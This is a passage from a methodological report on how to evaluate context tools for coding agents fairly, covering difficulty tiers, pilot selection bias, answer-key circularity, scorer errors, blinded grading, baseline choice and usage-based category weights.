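- how many extra instructions the edit has to follow

This produced 6,840 tasks, with n ranging from 5 to 200. A program checks each result by comparing the functions' outputs with those of a correct solution. Eight language models attempted the tasks without tools, and six agents attempted them with tools in GitHub Copilot's command-line software.

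The models without tools became less accurate as n grew, but the agents stayed close to perfect on everything except following many instructions. The agents used text search to find functions and wrote short scripts to make repetitive edits. A tier labelled "hard" because it had 200 functions instead of 5 would have been hard only for the models without tools.

The effort agents spent on reading and analysing code, which Balepur and colleagues call understanding, did grow with size. They looked for the same pattern in six models' recorded runs on SWE-bench Verified. The number of reading and analysing steps had a correlation of −0.200 with success, compared with −0.159 for the number of lines edited. Both correlations are weak and they differ only slightly. An agent that is already struggling may also read more, so this comparison alone doesn't show that understanding is what makes tasks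 hard.

Better evidence comes from a task that needs a lot of understanding and little editing. The agent gets two classes that do nearly the same thing in differently written code. It has to move the shared logic into a parent class and leave only the lines that behave differently. On this task, accuracy fell as the classes grew from 5 lines to 200. The edited code still behaved correctly in more than 90% of cases, so most failures came from not recognising that two lines were equivalent. Accuracy improved when the two classes used the same variable names, which suggests that agents rely on names more than they should.

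These programs are artificial, and all the agents ran in the same software. Still, the result gives suite authors a better way to make questions harder. Adding files mostly tests search, which agents do well. Asking whether two retry routines behave the same way is harder for them, and it is also a fair test of a context tool advertised as helping with understanding.

### When the tool defines the tier

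The RIG study's medium tier consisted of questions whose answers were explicit in the map but not in the repository. Defining a tier this way can make a tool appear to help more as questions get harder, even when all the questions are equally difficult. Suppose an agent without a tool answers 70% of sixty equally difficult questions correctly. The tool holds the answers to thirty of them and raises accuracy on those to 95%. If the evaluators label those thirty "medium" and the others "easy", they will report a gain of 25 points on medium questions and none on easy ones.

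The remedy is to give each question two labels, one for its difficulty without the tool and one for whether the tool contains the answer. Evaluators can then compare questions of equal difficulty that differ only in the second label.

A tier of tasks that require a tool can be appropriate when the suite isn't meant to compare performance with and without that tool. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) studies whether models recognise that they need a tool, so it includes hard tasks that require one. In a check of the tiers with no tools available, models solved 69.4% of easy tasks, 54.4% of medium ones and 15.5% of hard ones. In a with/without comparison, a large gain on that hard tier would mostly confirm that its tasks were chosen to require a tool.

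### When a pilot picks the hard questions

Keeping only the questions that an agent gets wrong in a pilot without the tool can greatly inflate the tool's measured gain. Suppose the agent has a 70% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly. It will miss about 30 in the pilot. If the evaluators keep only those and run the same agent again without the tool, it will get about 21 right, because its chance on each is still 70%. If they add a useless tool for the second run, the score will still rise from 0 to about 21 out of 30, and the tool will appear to have added about 70 percentage points.

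Using the pilot to sort questions into tiers causes a similar error. The 70 questions the agent got right are labeled "easy" and the 30 it missed are labeled "hard". On a second run, accuracy falls from 100% to 70% on the easy tier and rises from 0% to 70% on the hard one. A tool added for the second run would therefore seem to improve accuracy on hard questions and reduce it on easy ones, even if the tool had no effect.

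The size of the error depends on how much luck there is in each answer. If m is the agent's average chance of success and v is the variance of that chance across questions, the share of missed questions that it should get right next time is

m − v / (1 − m)

In the example, every question has the same chance of being solved, so v is zero and the share is 70%. In Al-Haque and Johnson's data, m is 0.593 and v is about 0.207, so the share is only 8%. The true share is probably a little higher, because with five attempts per task some of the measured variance is luck. The agent in that data nearly always solved a task or nearly always failed it, so selecting its failures would have done much less damage. Evaluators can find out which case applies by running the pilot several times.

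### Ceiling effects and suites of hard questions

Easy questions limit how much a tool can improve an agent's score, which is called a ceiling effect. If an agent already answers 95% of them correctly, even a perfect tool can add only 5 percentage points, so a small gain is weak evidence of the tool's quality. In a tier of ten questions, an agent with 95% accuracy gets an average of only 0.5 questions wrong.

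Hard questions leave more room for a tool to improve an agent's score, but a suite made up mostly of them will exaggerate the tool's benefit for someone whose work is mostly easy. In a hypothetical example, one tool corrects half of the agent's mistakes in every tier, and another adds one unit to the agent's ability on the item response scale.

| | Accuracy without a tool | Gain from first tool | Gain from second tool |
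|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| Medium | 50% | 25.0 | 23.1 |
| Hard | 5% | 47.5 | 7.5 |
| Suite with 10% easy, 20% medium, 70% hard | | 38.5 | 10.2 |
| Work with 80% easy, 15% medium, 5% hard | | 8.1 | 6.3 |

The hard suite overstates the first tool's benefit for this work almost fivefold and the second tool's by about 60%. The second tool helps most on medium-difficulty questions, because agents using it still fail most of the hard ones. A tool also shows no gain on questions that the agent has no chance of answering with or without it, or on questions with a wrong answer key.

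It helps to report both the gain in points and the share of mistakes that the tool removed, because the share accounts for how few points a high-scoring agent has left to gain. However, the share becomes erratic when there are few mistakes. If an agent misses two questions out of forty and the tool corrects one, that single answer means the tool has removed half the mistakes.

### Testing whether the tiers are in order

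The basic test is to run several agents without the tool and check whether each one's accuracy falls from easy to medium to hard. These should not be the agents whose results determined the labels. All six models in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* and all eleven in *AIDABench* pass this test.

When tiers are small, correct difficulty labels can look wrong by chance. If an agent's true accuracy is 70% on easy questions and 50% on medium ones, and each tier has ten questions, the agent will score higher on the medium tier about one time in eight and tie about as often. Combining results from several repositories makes the tiers larger, and combining results from several agents makes each question's failure rate more stable. Evaluators can then calculate the rank correlation between the difficulty labels and those failure rates, which also shows how much the tiers overlap.

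The order of the tiers should also hold within each repository and category. If most hard questions are about the largest project, the tiers may only reflect which project a question came from.

Evaluators should check questions whose results don't match their difficulty tier before trusting the averages. An "easy" question that every agent fails may have a wrong answer key, and a "hard" question that every agent answers correctly may contain a shortcut, such as a code comment that gives away the answer. Evaluators should fix these problems before they run the tool.

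If the labels don't rank the questions by difficulty, the evaluators can group questions by how often agents answered them correctly without the tool. They then have to measure the tool's effect on separate runs. Otherwise, questions that landed in the hard group through bad luck will tend to score higher with the tool even if it doesn't help, and the increase will be counted as a gain.

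## Writing the answer key and choosing the comparison

Fair questions in sensible categories and tiers can still give a wrong estimate of the tool's effect if the scoring is faulty or the agent without the tool is unusually weak. Evaluators make many of their decisions about scoring and the comparison agent late, sometimes after seeing the answers.

### Tasks that need the ability and scores that show success

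*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which separates two requirements. A test has task validity when agents can complete its tasks if and only if they have the ability being tested. It has outcome validity when the score correctly shows whether the agent completed the task.

Their example of poor task validity is the airline part of τ-bench, which tests whether an agent can serve customers while following company rules. In 38% of the tasks, the customer wants something impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the agent passes if it leaves the database unchanged. An agent that does nothing therefore passes these tasks without knowing any of the rules, and it outscores an agent built on GPT-4o, which passed 35%. SWE-bench Verified has a problem with outcome validity.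 Fixing its bugs takes programming ability, but an incorrect fix can still pass the tests. Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks and found that seven had flaws in task validity and seven had flaws in outcome validity.

Guessing is the nearest equivalent to doing nothing in a question suite. An agent that knows nothing about a repository gets half of the yes-or-no questions right on average by guessing. This halves the measured effect of a tool. If the tool raises the share of questions the agent can answer from 60% to 80%, and the agent guesses on the rest, its expected score rises only from 80% to 90%.

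Evaluators can look for such questions by running the suite with a script that always replies "yes" or "0", and with a model that cannot see the repository. They should also try a reply that lists every component in the project. If the scorer only checks that the right names appear in the answer, this reply will pass every question about dependencies. The scorer has to count wrong names as errors, as well as missing ones.

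### Where scorers and experts disagree

In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (July 2026), Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues audited four benchmarks that test whether agents use software tools correctly, to measure how often the scorers are wrong. Three experts read the full record of each run, which took about eleven minutes per task, and decided whether the agent had done what the user wanted. The official score differed from their judgment on 92 of 496 tasks (18.5%).

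| Benchmark | Main scoring method | Tasks | Disagreements | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench Retail | Database state and required statements | 112 | 11 | 9.8% |
| MCP-Atlas | Model judge | 89 | 12 | 13.5% |
| BFCL v4 | Function calls and simulator state | 200 | 40 | 20.0% |
| LiveMCPBench | Model judge | 95 | 29 | 30.5% |

The main kinds of error could all occur in a question suite:

- **The answer key is wrong.** A user cancelled two flight reservations and asked what the other upcoming flights would cost. The agent correctly answered $708, but the scorer looked for "1628", a total that included cancelled flights.
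- **The scorer demands an exact match where the task does not.** BFCL failed some agents over punctuation or over data that had nothing to do with the request.
- **The scorer rewards inaction.** A user asked to return two orders, and the agent passed the user on to a human without returning anything. It passed because the database matched the expected state, which was also unchanged.
- **A model judge credits work that the agent did not do.** This can happen when the judge relies on the agent's final answer and does not check what the agent did.

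Model judges can also be inconsistent. LiveMCPBench's judge writes new marking criteria for every task on each run. In 23 complete runs with the same agent, scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points. Some of that variation comes from the agent, which also started afresh on each run. But an evaluator who ran each condition once with this setup would see a gap of more than ten points between them about one time in five, even if the tool had no effect.

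The audit used only one agent model per benchmark, and its authors promote a benchmark of their own, so its exact error rates may not hold elsewhere.

### How scoring errors change the tool effect

Let p be the share of an agent's answers that are really correct, f the share of correct answers that the scorer rejects, and g the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Then

measured score = p(1 − f) + (1 − p)g

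If f and g are the same with and without the tool, the measured tool effect is the true effect multiplied by (1 − f − g). With f at 10% and g at 5%, a true effect of 20 points is measured as 17 points. Errors that affect both conditions equally therefore make a useful tool look somewhat less useful.

Unequal errors are more dangerous because they can produce an apparent effect where none exists. Suppose the agent answers 80% of questions correctly with or without the tool, but the scorer rejects 5% of correct answers with the tool and 20% without it. The scores will be 76% and 64%, so a useless tool will appear to add 12 points.

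### An independent source for the answers

Copying answers from the tool's data puts the tool's mistakes into the answer key, so errors in the key no longer affect both sides of the comparison equally. Researchers who test search engines call this circularity. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) illustrates it with BM25, a standard method of ranking documents by keyword. If BM25's top ten results defined which documents were relevant, BM25 would get a perfect score.

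A milder version occurred in a 2024 competition for search systems, where organisers used a language model to judge which documents were relevant. According to *Judging the Judges* (2025), Clarke and Dietz built an entry with the same method that had produced those judgements, and it consistently scored higher against them than against human judgements. Evaluators who generate an answer key with a method similar to their tool's can expect the same bias.

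The best independent source of answers depends on the question. For build dependencies, it can be the build itself. For callers of a function in a statically typed language, an evaluator can rename the function and see where compilation fails, although this misses calls that the program constructs at run time. For behaviour, the evaluator can run the code.

For open questions, Yang and colleagues use answers that developers had accepted in public discussions, with a weighted checklist of the facts a good answer should contain. Lyu and colleagues had Claude Code draft the reference answers, then compared them with what people found by exploring the code independently. This comparison catches many errors, but a key drafted by an agent that reads files may still emphasise what such agents find easily, which could lower the score of a tool that finds other things.

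When the tool's answer differs from the key, someone should read the code to find the correct answer. They should also check some of the answers that match the key, because both may be missing the same thing.

### Changing the key after the runs

Evaluators often add accepted wordings to the answer key after seeing replies, as Cherny-Shahar and Yehudai did. Re-scoring both conditions after each change is essential, but it does not remove all the bias.

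Suppose a scoring script wrongly rejects six answers out of 100 in each condition, with and without the tool. The evaluators read only the rejected answers from runs with the tool and add all six wordings to the key. When they re-score everything, the agent with the tool gains six points. The agent without it gains only where it used the same wordings, perhaps on one question, so the new key adds five points to the measured effect of the tool.

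To avoid this, evaluators should mix the rejected answers from both conditions, remove the labels, and decide whether to accept each wording before they re-score all the runs. They should also check some accepted answers, since a review of rejections alone can only raise scores. Reporting the result under both the original and the final key shows readers how much the changes affected it.

### Graders who know which condition they are marking

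*Blinded Outcome Assessment Was Infrequently Used and Poorly Reported in Open Trials* cites reviews of medical trials in which assessors who knew which patients had received the treatment exaggerated its effects by 27% to 68%, depending on the type of outcome.

The bias seems to depend on how much judgement an outcome requires. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* found almost no difference in an analysis that combined objective and subjective outcomes. For subjective yes-or-no outcomes, however, trials with unblinded assessors had odds ratios on average 36% more favourable to the treatment. *The impact of blinding on trial results* rates most of the evidence as low certainty, but rates studies that compared blinded and unblinded assessors within the same trial as moderate certainty.

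If coding suites behave similarly, knowing the condition should affect a grader's scores little when the answer is a component's name and more when the answer explains how failed payments are retried. Removing the labels may not hide the condition, because an answer that mentions "graph nodes" reveals it. A script can remove such phrases and put all answers in the same format. Evaluators can then ask graders to guess the condition. The blinding has failed if the graders are right much more than half the time.

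At least two people should grade each open answer independently, and the report should give their agreement. Raw agreement can mislead. If two graders each mark 85% of answers correct, they will agree on 74.5% by chance alone. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

With 90% observed agreement, kappa is (0.90 − 0.745) / 0.255, or about 0.61. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

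*Deep Agentic Search for Repository-Level Code Question Answering* (2026) shows that blind grading of open-ended coding answers is feasible. Its raters did not know which condition, system or model produced each answer. Their agreement on whether an answer passed, partly passed or failed was 0.81 by Fleiss' kappa, which works for more than two raters.

In *DeepRepoQA* (2026), three experts agreed well when grading correctness, completeness, relevance and reasoning (0.82 to 0.84 on a similar scale), but much less when grading clarity (0.32). Including clarity in the total score adds noise and gives graders more room to favour one condition.

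### Model graders that reward a familiar form

Model graders are cheaper than people and can be blinded just as easily, but an answer's form may affect their grades. In *Judging the Judges* (not the 2025 paper of the same name), Soumik (2026) gave five models pairs of answers with identical content, one with markdown formatting (headings, bullets and bold type) and one in plain prose. Four of the five strongly preferred markdown. On a sample of 30 pairs, those four chose it 73% to 97% of the time, while two people chose it 57% of the time on average. Three of the five also preferred longer answers, and one slightly preferred shorter ones. All five are older models, so evaluators should repeat the test with the judge they plan to use.

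A marking scheme can build in a similar preference. The judge in *Code-QA-Bench* (2026) gives up to five points each for accuracy, completeness and "specificity", which means naming specific files and functions. Context tools typically return lists of such names, so an agent with a tool may include more of them even when they add nothing. Two answers that are equally accurate and complete but score 5 and 2 for specificity differ by 3 points out of 15, or 20 points on a scale of 100. Adding redundant code that does not change what a program does can also mislead judges, according to an experiment cited in *Bias in the Loop* (2026).

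The remedies are to put all answers in the same plain format and to have the judge check each answer for a fixed list of facts. Evaluators can test the judge by adding headings or unnecessary file paths to some answers and seeing whether the scores change.

They should also compare the judge with human graders separately for each condition, because an overall figure can hide differences in agreement. In *Deep Agentic Search*, the kappa between the judge and the human majority was 0.74 overall, but 0.78 for one search method and 0.69 for the other, whose answers were longer and more complex.

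### What the agent without the tool should have

A with/without comparison depends as much on the agent without the tool as on the tool itself. In this invented example, an agent with text search and a context tool answers 85% of questions correctly:

| What the agent has instead of the tool | Accuracy | Apparent tool effect |
|---|---|---|
| File reading only | 60% | 25 points |
| File reading and text search | 72% | 13 points |
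| The same, plus a language server | 77% | 8 points |
| File reading, text search and a plain-text summary of the tool's facts | 83% | 2 points |

A language server lets a code editor jump to a function's definition or list its uses. Comparing the tool with file reading alone shows that some extra help is useful, but a developer whose agent already has text search would not gain 25 points. Comparing the tool with the summary tests whether it adds anything beyond the facts in the summary. If it doesn't, the result shows only that the information helps, and a text file could provide that information.

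In *Code Isn't Memory*, Bhola, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) tested SuperCoder, a coding agent made by their employer, with and without its structural index of the code on 91 issue-derived tasks. They also tested OpenCode, an independent agent that relies on text search. All three setups used the same language model.

| | SuperCoder with index | SuperCoder without index | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
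| A file that needed changing was among the first five the agent reached | 84.5% | 44.3% | 75.3% |
| Resolve rate | 50.4% | 41.9% | 45.3% |

On the tasks each pair of agents shared, SuperCoder with its index scored 39.6 points higher at finding files than SuperCoder without it, but only 8.1 points higher than OpenCode. Its resolve rate was 7.9 points higher than without the index and 6.0 points higher than OpenCode's, though the lead over OpenCode could be due to chance. SuperCoder without the index still had text search, so its poor result may mean that its design relies on the index. Switching off the index isolates its effect within SuperCoder. The comparison with OpenCode is closer to the choice a developer actually makes, but the two agents also differ in other ways.

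Bhola and colleagues also avoided an older scoring rule that would have favoured their tool. That rule counted every file path the agent had seen, including paths in the index's lists of results. They counted a file only if the agent itself then searched for, read or edited it.

Ordinary text search can be a strong baseline. *How Much Static Structure Do Code Agents Need?* (2026) tested LocAgent, which navigates a graph of the code, on a benchmark derived from issues. LocAgent ranked the right function in its top five in 59.5% of cases, 23.7 percentage points lower than an agent that mainly used text search.

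Toolmakers can reasonably object, as Cherny-Shahar and Yehudai do, that developers rarely have such a summary. But a team could ask its agent to write one, so a claim about the tool's particular format or queries still needs that comparison.

Both agents should also get the same general advice. Hu and colleagues wrote seven principles for agents, such as reusing code they had already read and not rerunning tests without a reason. With these principles in the prompt, cost fell by 7.9% to 41.7% in six of eight settings. If a tool comes with instructions like these and only the agent with the tool gets them, the measured effect of the tool will include the effect of the advice.

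### Including the cost of the index

An efficiency measurement that starts when the agent receives a question omits the work of building the index. If the index costs I to build, and each question costs b without the tool and t with it, the tool saves money only after I / (b − t) questions. An index that costs $6 and lowers the cost per question from $0.30 to $0.25 pays for itself after 120 questions. If changes to the code require a new index every 50 questions, each index is replaced before it recovers its cost.

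For some tools this overhead is negligible. CodeGraph indexed the 362 files of the Hono web framework in 1.7 seconds. The overhead can be large if a language model has to summarise every file, or if somebody has to write the map by hand, as with five of the RIG repositories. *Does a Language Server Save Tokens for Coding Agents?* (2026) proposes measuring how often installation succeeds in each programming language, how long the first start takes, how long the index takes to update after an edit, and how many tokens the agent then spends on rereading code. A team could use these figures to estimate the overhead for its own pattern of work.

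Failed installations also belong in the result. Hu and colleagues could not run CodeGraph on 13 of their 100 SWE-bench Pro tasks, so they compared costs on the other 87. This is a reasonable way to measure what the tool does when it works. But if all 100 tasks cost the same and a tool saves 10% on 87 of them and nothing on the other 13, the average saving for someone who tries it on every task is 8.7%.

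### Checking that the agent used the tool

A log of tool use should record whether the tool was available in each run, when the agent called it and what it returned. Evaluators can then tell whether the tool failed to connect, the agent never called it, or the agent called it but disregarded the results.

In *CodeCompass* (2026), agents did not call the graph tool in 61% of runs. When they called it, they scored 99.4% on the study's navigation measure. That score does not show how much the tool would help if agents called it in every run, because they may have called it mainly on tasks that suited it.

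Evaluators should therefore report the difference in average score between all the runs with the tool available and all the runs without it. If the tool has no effect when the agent ignores it, they can estimate its effect when used by dividing this difference by the share of runs with the tool available in which the agent used it. If that share is 39%, an overall gain of 4 points would mean a gain of about 10 points in the runs where the agent used the tool. A developer who installs the tool would get the 4-point gain, unless they can make the agent use it more often.

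A connection failure can easily go unnoticed, as it did in the first attempt at the independent test of CodeGraph on Hono, from June 2026. A missing setting kept CodeGraph from connecting, so the agent used its ordinary search tools. The tester was therefore comparing two identical conditions, but the numbers looked plausible. The tester then fixed the setting and repeated the experiment, checking the connection in every run.

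With CodeGraph connected, the average number of tool calls per question fell 55%, from 14.0 to 6.3. The average cost rose 6.8%, whereas it had fallen in the makers' benchmark. Cost rose despite the fewer calls because CodeGraph returned large blocks of information that stayed in the agent's context for the rest of the conversation.

This is one person's test of one repository, with five questions and four runs of each question per condition, or 40 runs in total. One question, about how Hono supports different runtime environments, accounts for almost three-quarters of the reduction in tool calls. Without that question, the reduction is 29% and the cost increase is 21%.

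## Measuring what developers ask agents to do

Evaluators can set category weights using public usage data from three 2026 studies, but the studies' estimates for requests to explain a project's code range from 6% to 18%. Before using one of these figures, an evaluator needs to know whose requests it covers and how the researchers counted them.

### Requests in JetBrains tools

Slinko and colleagues collected 4,782 sessions in which software engineers used coding agents inside JetBrains programming tools. The sessions contain about 14,000 user messages, about three per session. A language model gave each message one of 16 labels, such as new feature, bug fix, refactoring, planning or code review. If a message contained several requests, the model had to label the main one.

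Just over half of the sessions (50.9%) had a single message. To focus on longer interactions, the researchers studied the 33% of sessions with at least three messages. In these, 6.1% of messages were requests to explain the project's own code and 9.7% were general programming questions. New features and bug fixes, which are nearly all of SWE-Bench Pro, made up well under half of the messages.

The 6.1% therefore leaves out two-thirds of the sessions, including any in which a developer asks one question about the code, reads the answer and closes the window.

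The labels are also uncertain. When three models classified the same 100 sessions, pairs of models agreed on the labels for 73.7% to 79.2% of messages, averaging 76.1%. There were no human labels to compare them with, so nobody knows how often the models agreed on a wrong label.

Small shares are especially sensitive to such errors. Suppose the classifier recognises a share r of the real requests for explanation and wrongly gives that label to a share q of all other messages. If the measured share is m, the true share is

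w = (m − q) / (r − q)

If the measured share m is 6.1%, the true share is 4.0% when the classifier finds 80% of the real requests and mislabels 3% of the others. It is 8.6% when the classifier finds 60% and mislabels 1%. These error rates are hypothetical, but both pairs are consistent with the agreement between the models.

### Two larger public collections

*SWE-chat* gets its data from Entire, an open-source tool that records sessions with coding agents and links them to the resulting code changes. Developers choose to install it and to publish the recordings with their code. The September 2026 release has almost 18,000 sessions and 229,000 user messages, from 589 users and more than 700 repositories.

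The most common specific request was to understand existing code or behaviour, at 18.2% of messages. Version control accounted for 12.6%, and writing new code and debugging for 12.1% each. The classifier labelled another 31.5% "other", partly because it saw each message without the surrounding conversation and could not interpret a reply like "try the second one". Excluding "other", the share for understanding rises to 26.6%. The classifier matched the agreed human label on 76 of 100 messages, about as often as two people labelling independently agreed with each other.

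*Programming by Chat* (Tang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is a study of chat histories that developers had committed to public repositories. A tool called SpecStory saves these histories as text files in the project folder. The researchers searched GitHub for the files in March 2026 and analysed 74,998 messages from 11,579 sessions by 899 developers using Cursor or GitHub Copilot. They left out 1,705 sessions with command-line agents, whose logs mix users' messages with output from tools.

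Each message could have more than one of 20 labels. The most common were changing existing or unfinished code (24.8%) and describing a malfunction (14.8%). Requests to understand the project made up 8.2%, and requests to build something new made up 5.9%.

| | Slinko and colleagues | *SWE-chat* | Tang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Agent sessions in JetBrains tools | Recordings that developers opted to publish | Chat files committed to public repositories |
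| Sessions | 4,782, of which a third studied | Almost 18,000 | 11,579 |
| Labels | One of 16 | One of 8 | One or more of 20 |
| Check against people | None | 76% correct on 100 messages | F1 score of 0.80 on 400 messages |
| Requests to understand the project | 6.1% | 18.2% | 8.2% |

The F1 score combines missed labels with wrongly assigned ones, and 1 is perfect.

Tang and colleagues also read samples of the messages in each category. Developers who wanted to understand a project mostly asked about its behaviour, its output or the logic of a feature, as in "How does the system determine the icon's latitude and longitude?" Questions about what a piece of code does or what calls it were comparatively rare, so even 8.2% is too high a weight for a suite of questions about callers.

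### Why the mixes differ

Some of the disagreement comes from using different labels. Slinko and colleagues sampled 1,000 sessions from each of three public collections, including SWE-chat, and applied their own 16 labels. In SWE-chat's longer sessions, they found mostly planning and requests to run something. SWE-chat's own scheme has no label for either, so such messages fall under other labels.

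The collections still differed when sorted with the same labels. The SpecStory sample was closest to the JetBrains sessions but had more planning. The third collection, DataClaw, consists of sessions that its community shared, and contains mostly short instructions to carry out operations. Because the products, users and collection methods all differ, the researchers conclude that none of these mixes of requests is realistic for everyone. They recommend stating which users a benchmark is meant to represent.

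Data from other products support this conclusion. Shi, Jie and colleagues (2026), in *Trace2Eval*, sampled an agent's traffic from June and July 2026 and identified 14,603 coding sessions. Bug fixing made up 13.8% of the sessions with a task label, compared with 67.4% of 1,531 tasks pooled from three versions of SWE-bench. Nearly half of the coding sessions had no task label, and including them lowers the bug-fixing share to 7.2%. By contrast, *Seed2.0 Model Card* (2026) reports that bug fixing was the most common task among its users. They worked mainly on the visible parts of websites and used the Vue.js framework more than three times as often as React, which the card attributes to Vue's popularity in mainland China.

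### Fitting a benchmark to named users

Slinko and colleagues describe a seven-step procedure for adapting a benchmark to a particular group of users:

1. **Name the users.** The description should include the product, the period and any filter, such as a minimum number of messages. Changing the filter changes the mix.
2. **Sample their messages.** The agent's replies and the code are unnecessary, which reduces the privacy risk. The sample should be large enough that drawing whole sessions from it at random, with repeats, gives similar results each time.
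3. **Classify the messages.** The label definitions should be fixed beforehand. If several models often disagree, the definitions need revision before the measurement.
4. **Measure the mix.** This covers the length of sessions, the kinds of request and how often one kind follows another.
5. **Find the gaps.** The evaluators classify the benchmark's own tasks in the same way and look for requests that are common among users but missing from the benchmark. If they have no reliable way to check a kind of request, they should report it as uncovered.
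6. **Select the tasks.** From several versions of each task, they choose the ones that bring the benchmark closest to the measured mix.
7. **Test rare but serious requests separately.** Matching frequencies pushes these towards zero, although a destructive command or a missed security fault can do great damage. They need their own tasks and their own score.

Anyone building a small question suite can ignore session length and the order of requests if each question stands alone. They still need to identify the users, label the messages and the questions in the same way, and list what the suite leaves out.

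The researchers suggest that a team with no usage data start with the public collection closest to its situation and state that it is a substitute.

### The alignment score

To measure how well a benchmark matches its intended users, Slinko and colleagues compare three pairs of distributions: session lengths (L), types of request (T) and transitions between types (R). For each pair, let P_i be the share of item i among the users, Q_i its share in the benchmark, and M_i the average of the two. Then

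S = 1 − ½ Σ P_i·log₂(P_i / M_i) − ½ Σ Q_i·log₂(Q_i / M_i)

alignment score = 100 × (S_L × S_T × S_R)^(1/3)

An item with a share of zero adds nothing to its own sum. S is 1 when the two distributions are identical and 0 when they have no items in common.

The published example uses 700 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro. Each original task is a single message, but every session in the target has at least three, so S_L and the overall score would both be 0. The researchers therefore had a model split each issue into three messages before scoring. The component scores were then 0.491, 0.740 and 0.582. Their product is 0.211, and its cube root, multiplied by 100, is the alignment score of 59.6.

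Next, they added 454 questions about the repository to 255 of the tasks. They used a computer search to decide how many questions each task received and where to put them. The components rose to 0.840, 0.815 and 0.688, whose product is 0.471, and the score rose to 77.8.

Most of that improvement comes from session length, since the change in S_L alone would have raised the score to 71.3. The smaller change in S_T, from 0.740 to 0.815, is the one that matters for choosing category weights.

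A benchmark can also score high while missing much of what users ask for. If half of users' requests are bug fixes and half are explanations, a benchmark with only bug fixes still gets an S_T of 0.69. In the JetBrains example, the researchers list planning, code review, refactoring, debugging, running things and general questions as still uncovered. The added explanation questions also leave out some that developers ask, such as why a project has a certain architecture, because a script had to be able to produce evidence for each answer from the repository.

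The same changes can have a different effect for other users. In a smaller test with 64 tasks and SWE-chat as the target, splitting the issues into three messages worsened the match in session length, lowering S_L from 0.370 to 0.254.

The alignment score cannot be converted into an error in the tool effect, but total variation, a simpler measure that Shi and colleagues use, can. Total variation is half the sum of the differences in shares, which is the quantity that limits the error in the weighting formula. In Shi and colleagues' data, 53.1% of sessions with a task label were programming, compared with all of the SWE-bench tasks, so the total variation is 0.47. If the tool's effect varies by 10 points between broad task types, the effect measured on the SWE-bench mix could be off by up to 4.7 points for these users.

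Their published distance is larger, at 0.72, apparently because they count sessions without a task label as a separate category. They also selected 300 sessions whose category mix differed from the traffic's by only 0.01 on this measure. But they then removed trivial edits, simple requests for information and some other sessions, leaving 129 tasks. Even if the category shares still match, the remaining tasks in each category are harder than those in the traffic.

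### What the pilot found about cost and success

Slinko and colleagues tested four models on the 700 tasks, with three runs of each version. One version gave the agent the whole issue at once and the other gave it in several steps, with the same tests and required code change. Giving the issue in steps roughly doubled the agent's cost but did not consistently change the resolve rate. A context tool's measured saving could therefore depend on whether evaluators deliver tasks in one message or several, and a report should state which they used.

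The models answered between 69.8% and 83.0% of the added repository questions correctly, according to a model grader. On a subset of 64 tasks, the researchers varied whether the questions came before the coding work, after it or in between. Resolve rates showed no consistent difference, so answering questions about the repository first apparently did not make the agents noticeably better at coding. This is weak evidence about repository questions in general, because the question writers had to avoid revealing anything about the solution.

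### What a small share implies for the overall effect

Suppose a context tool improves an agent's success rate by 10 points on requests to explain the project's code, and nobody has tested it on anything else. If these requests are a share w of the total and the effect on all others averages D points, the overall effect is

10w + D(1 − w)

Explanations make up 6.1% of requests (w), so they contribute 0.6 points to the overall effect. If the tool's effect on the other requests (D) could be anywhere from −5 to +5 points, those requests contribute between −4.7 and +4.7 points, and the overall effect lies between about −4.1 and +5.3. The suite's result is accurate for explanations, but it can't show whether the tool helps or harms the agent overall.

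A larger share narrows the range only slowly:

| Share of explanation requests | Contribution of the 10-point gain | Range of the overall effect |
|---|---|---|
| 6.1% (JetBrains, longer sessions) | 0.6 | −4.1 to +5.3 |
| 18.2% (SWE-chat) | 1.8 | −2.3 to +5.9 |
| 26.6% (SWE-chat without "other") | 2.7 | −1.0 to +6.3 |

If explanations make up 6.1% of requests, a loss of 0.65 points on other requests would cancel the benefit. For an overall gain despite a 5-point loss on those other requests, the tool would have to add 77 points on explanations.

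More explanation questions would barely improve the overall estimate. An error of 5 points in the effect on explanations changes the overall figure by 0.3 points, while the same error in D, the effect on everything else, changes it by 4.7. If tests on bug fixes, new features and other common requests established that D is between −1 and +1, the overall effect would be between −0.3 and +1.5. An evaluator with a limited budget should spend most of it on tests of these other requests.

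### Questions that agents ask themselves

Toolmakers can rightly object that counting developers' messages understates how often an agent needs to know where a feature is implemented and what depends on it. An agent has to find this out when it fixes a bug, even if the developer never asks.

Records of agents' actions support this. In *SWE-chat*, dedicated commands for reading and searching files account for 23% of about 2 million actions, and some of the general shell commands also read files. The share can be much higher on repository issues. In *Can Coding Agents Solve Repository-Level Issues with Rendered Code?* (2026), 40.1% of a baseline agent's actions were reading and 31.0% were searching. More reasoning can also lead to more exploration. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (2026) reports that exploration and reading rose from 14.4 to 27.1 actions per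 run between the lowest and highest effort settings it compared.

When Hu and colleagues gave agents CodeGraph for tasks derived from issues, the agents used it in 74% to 97.5% of tasks, depending on the setting. They used it mainly to read source code and find named items, and rarely to list callers or work out the effects of a change. A question suite that concentrates on callers and change effects would mainly test functions that agents seldom used in that study.

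Better lookups also may not help agents complete more tasks, even if agents look things up often. Suppose an agent fails 40% of bug fixes, a tenth of those failures happen because it missed a dependency, and the tool prevents half of these. The tool then raises the success rate by 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 2 percentage points, however many searches the agent makes. It may save more time than that suggests, since it can also shorten searches that would have succeeded anyway.

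The reply is a reason to expect the tool to help with requests other than explanations, but it doesn't justify giving explanations more weight. If evaluators measure the tool's effect on complete bug fixes, the result already includes any benefit from the agent's own lookups, so adding weight to the explanation questions would count that benefit twice.

### Who and what usage data leave out

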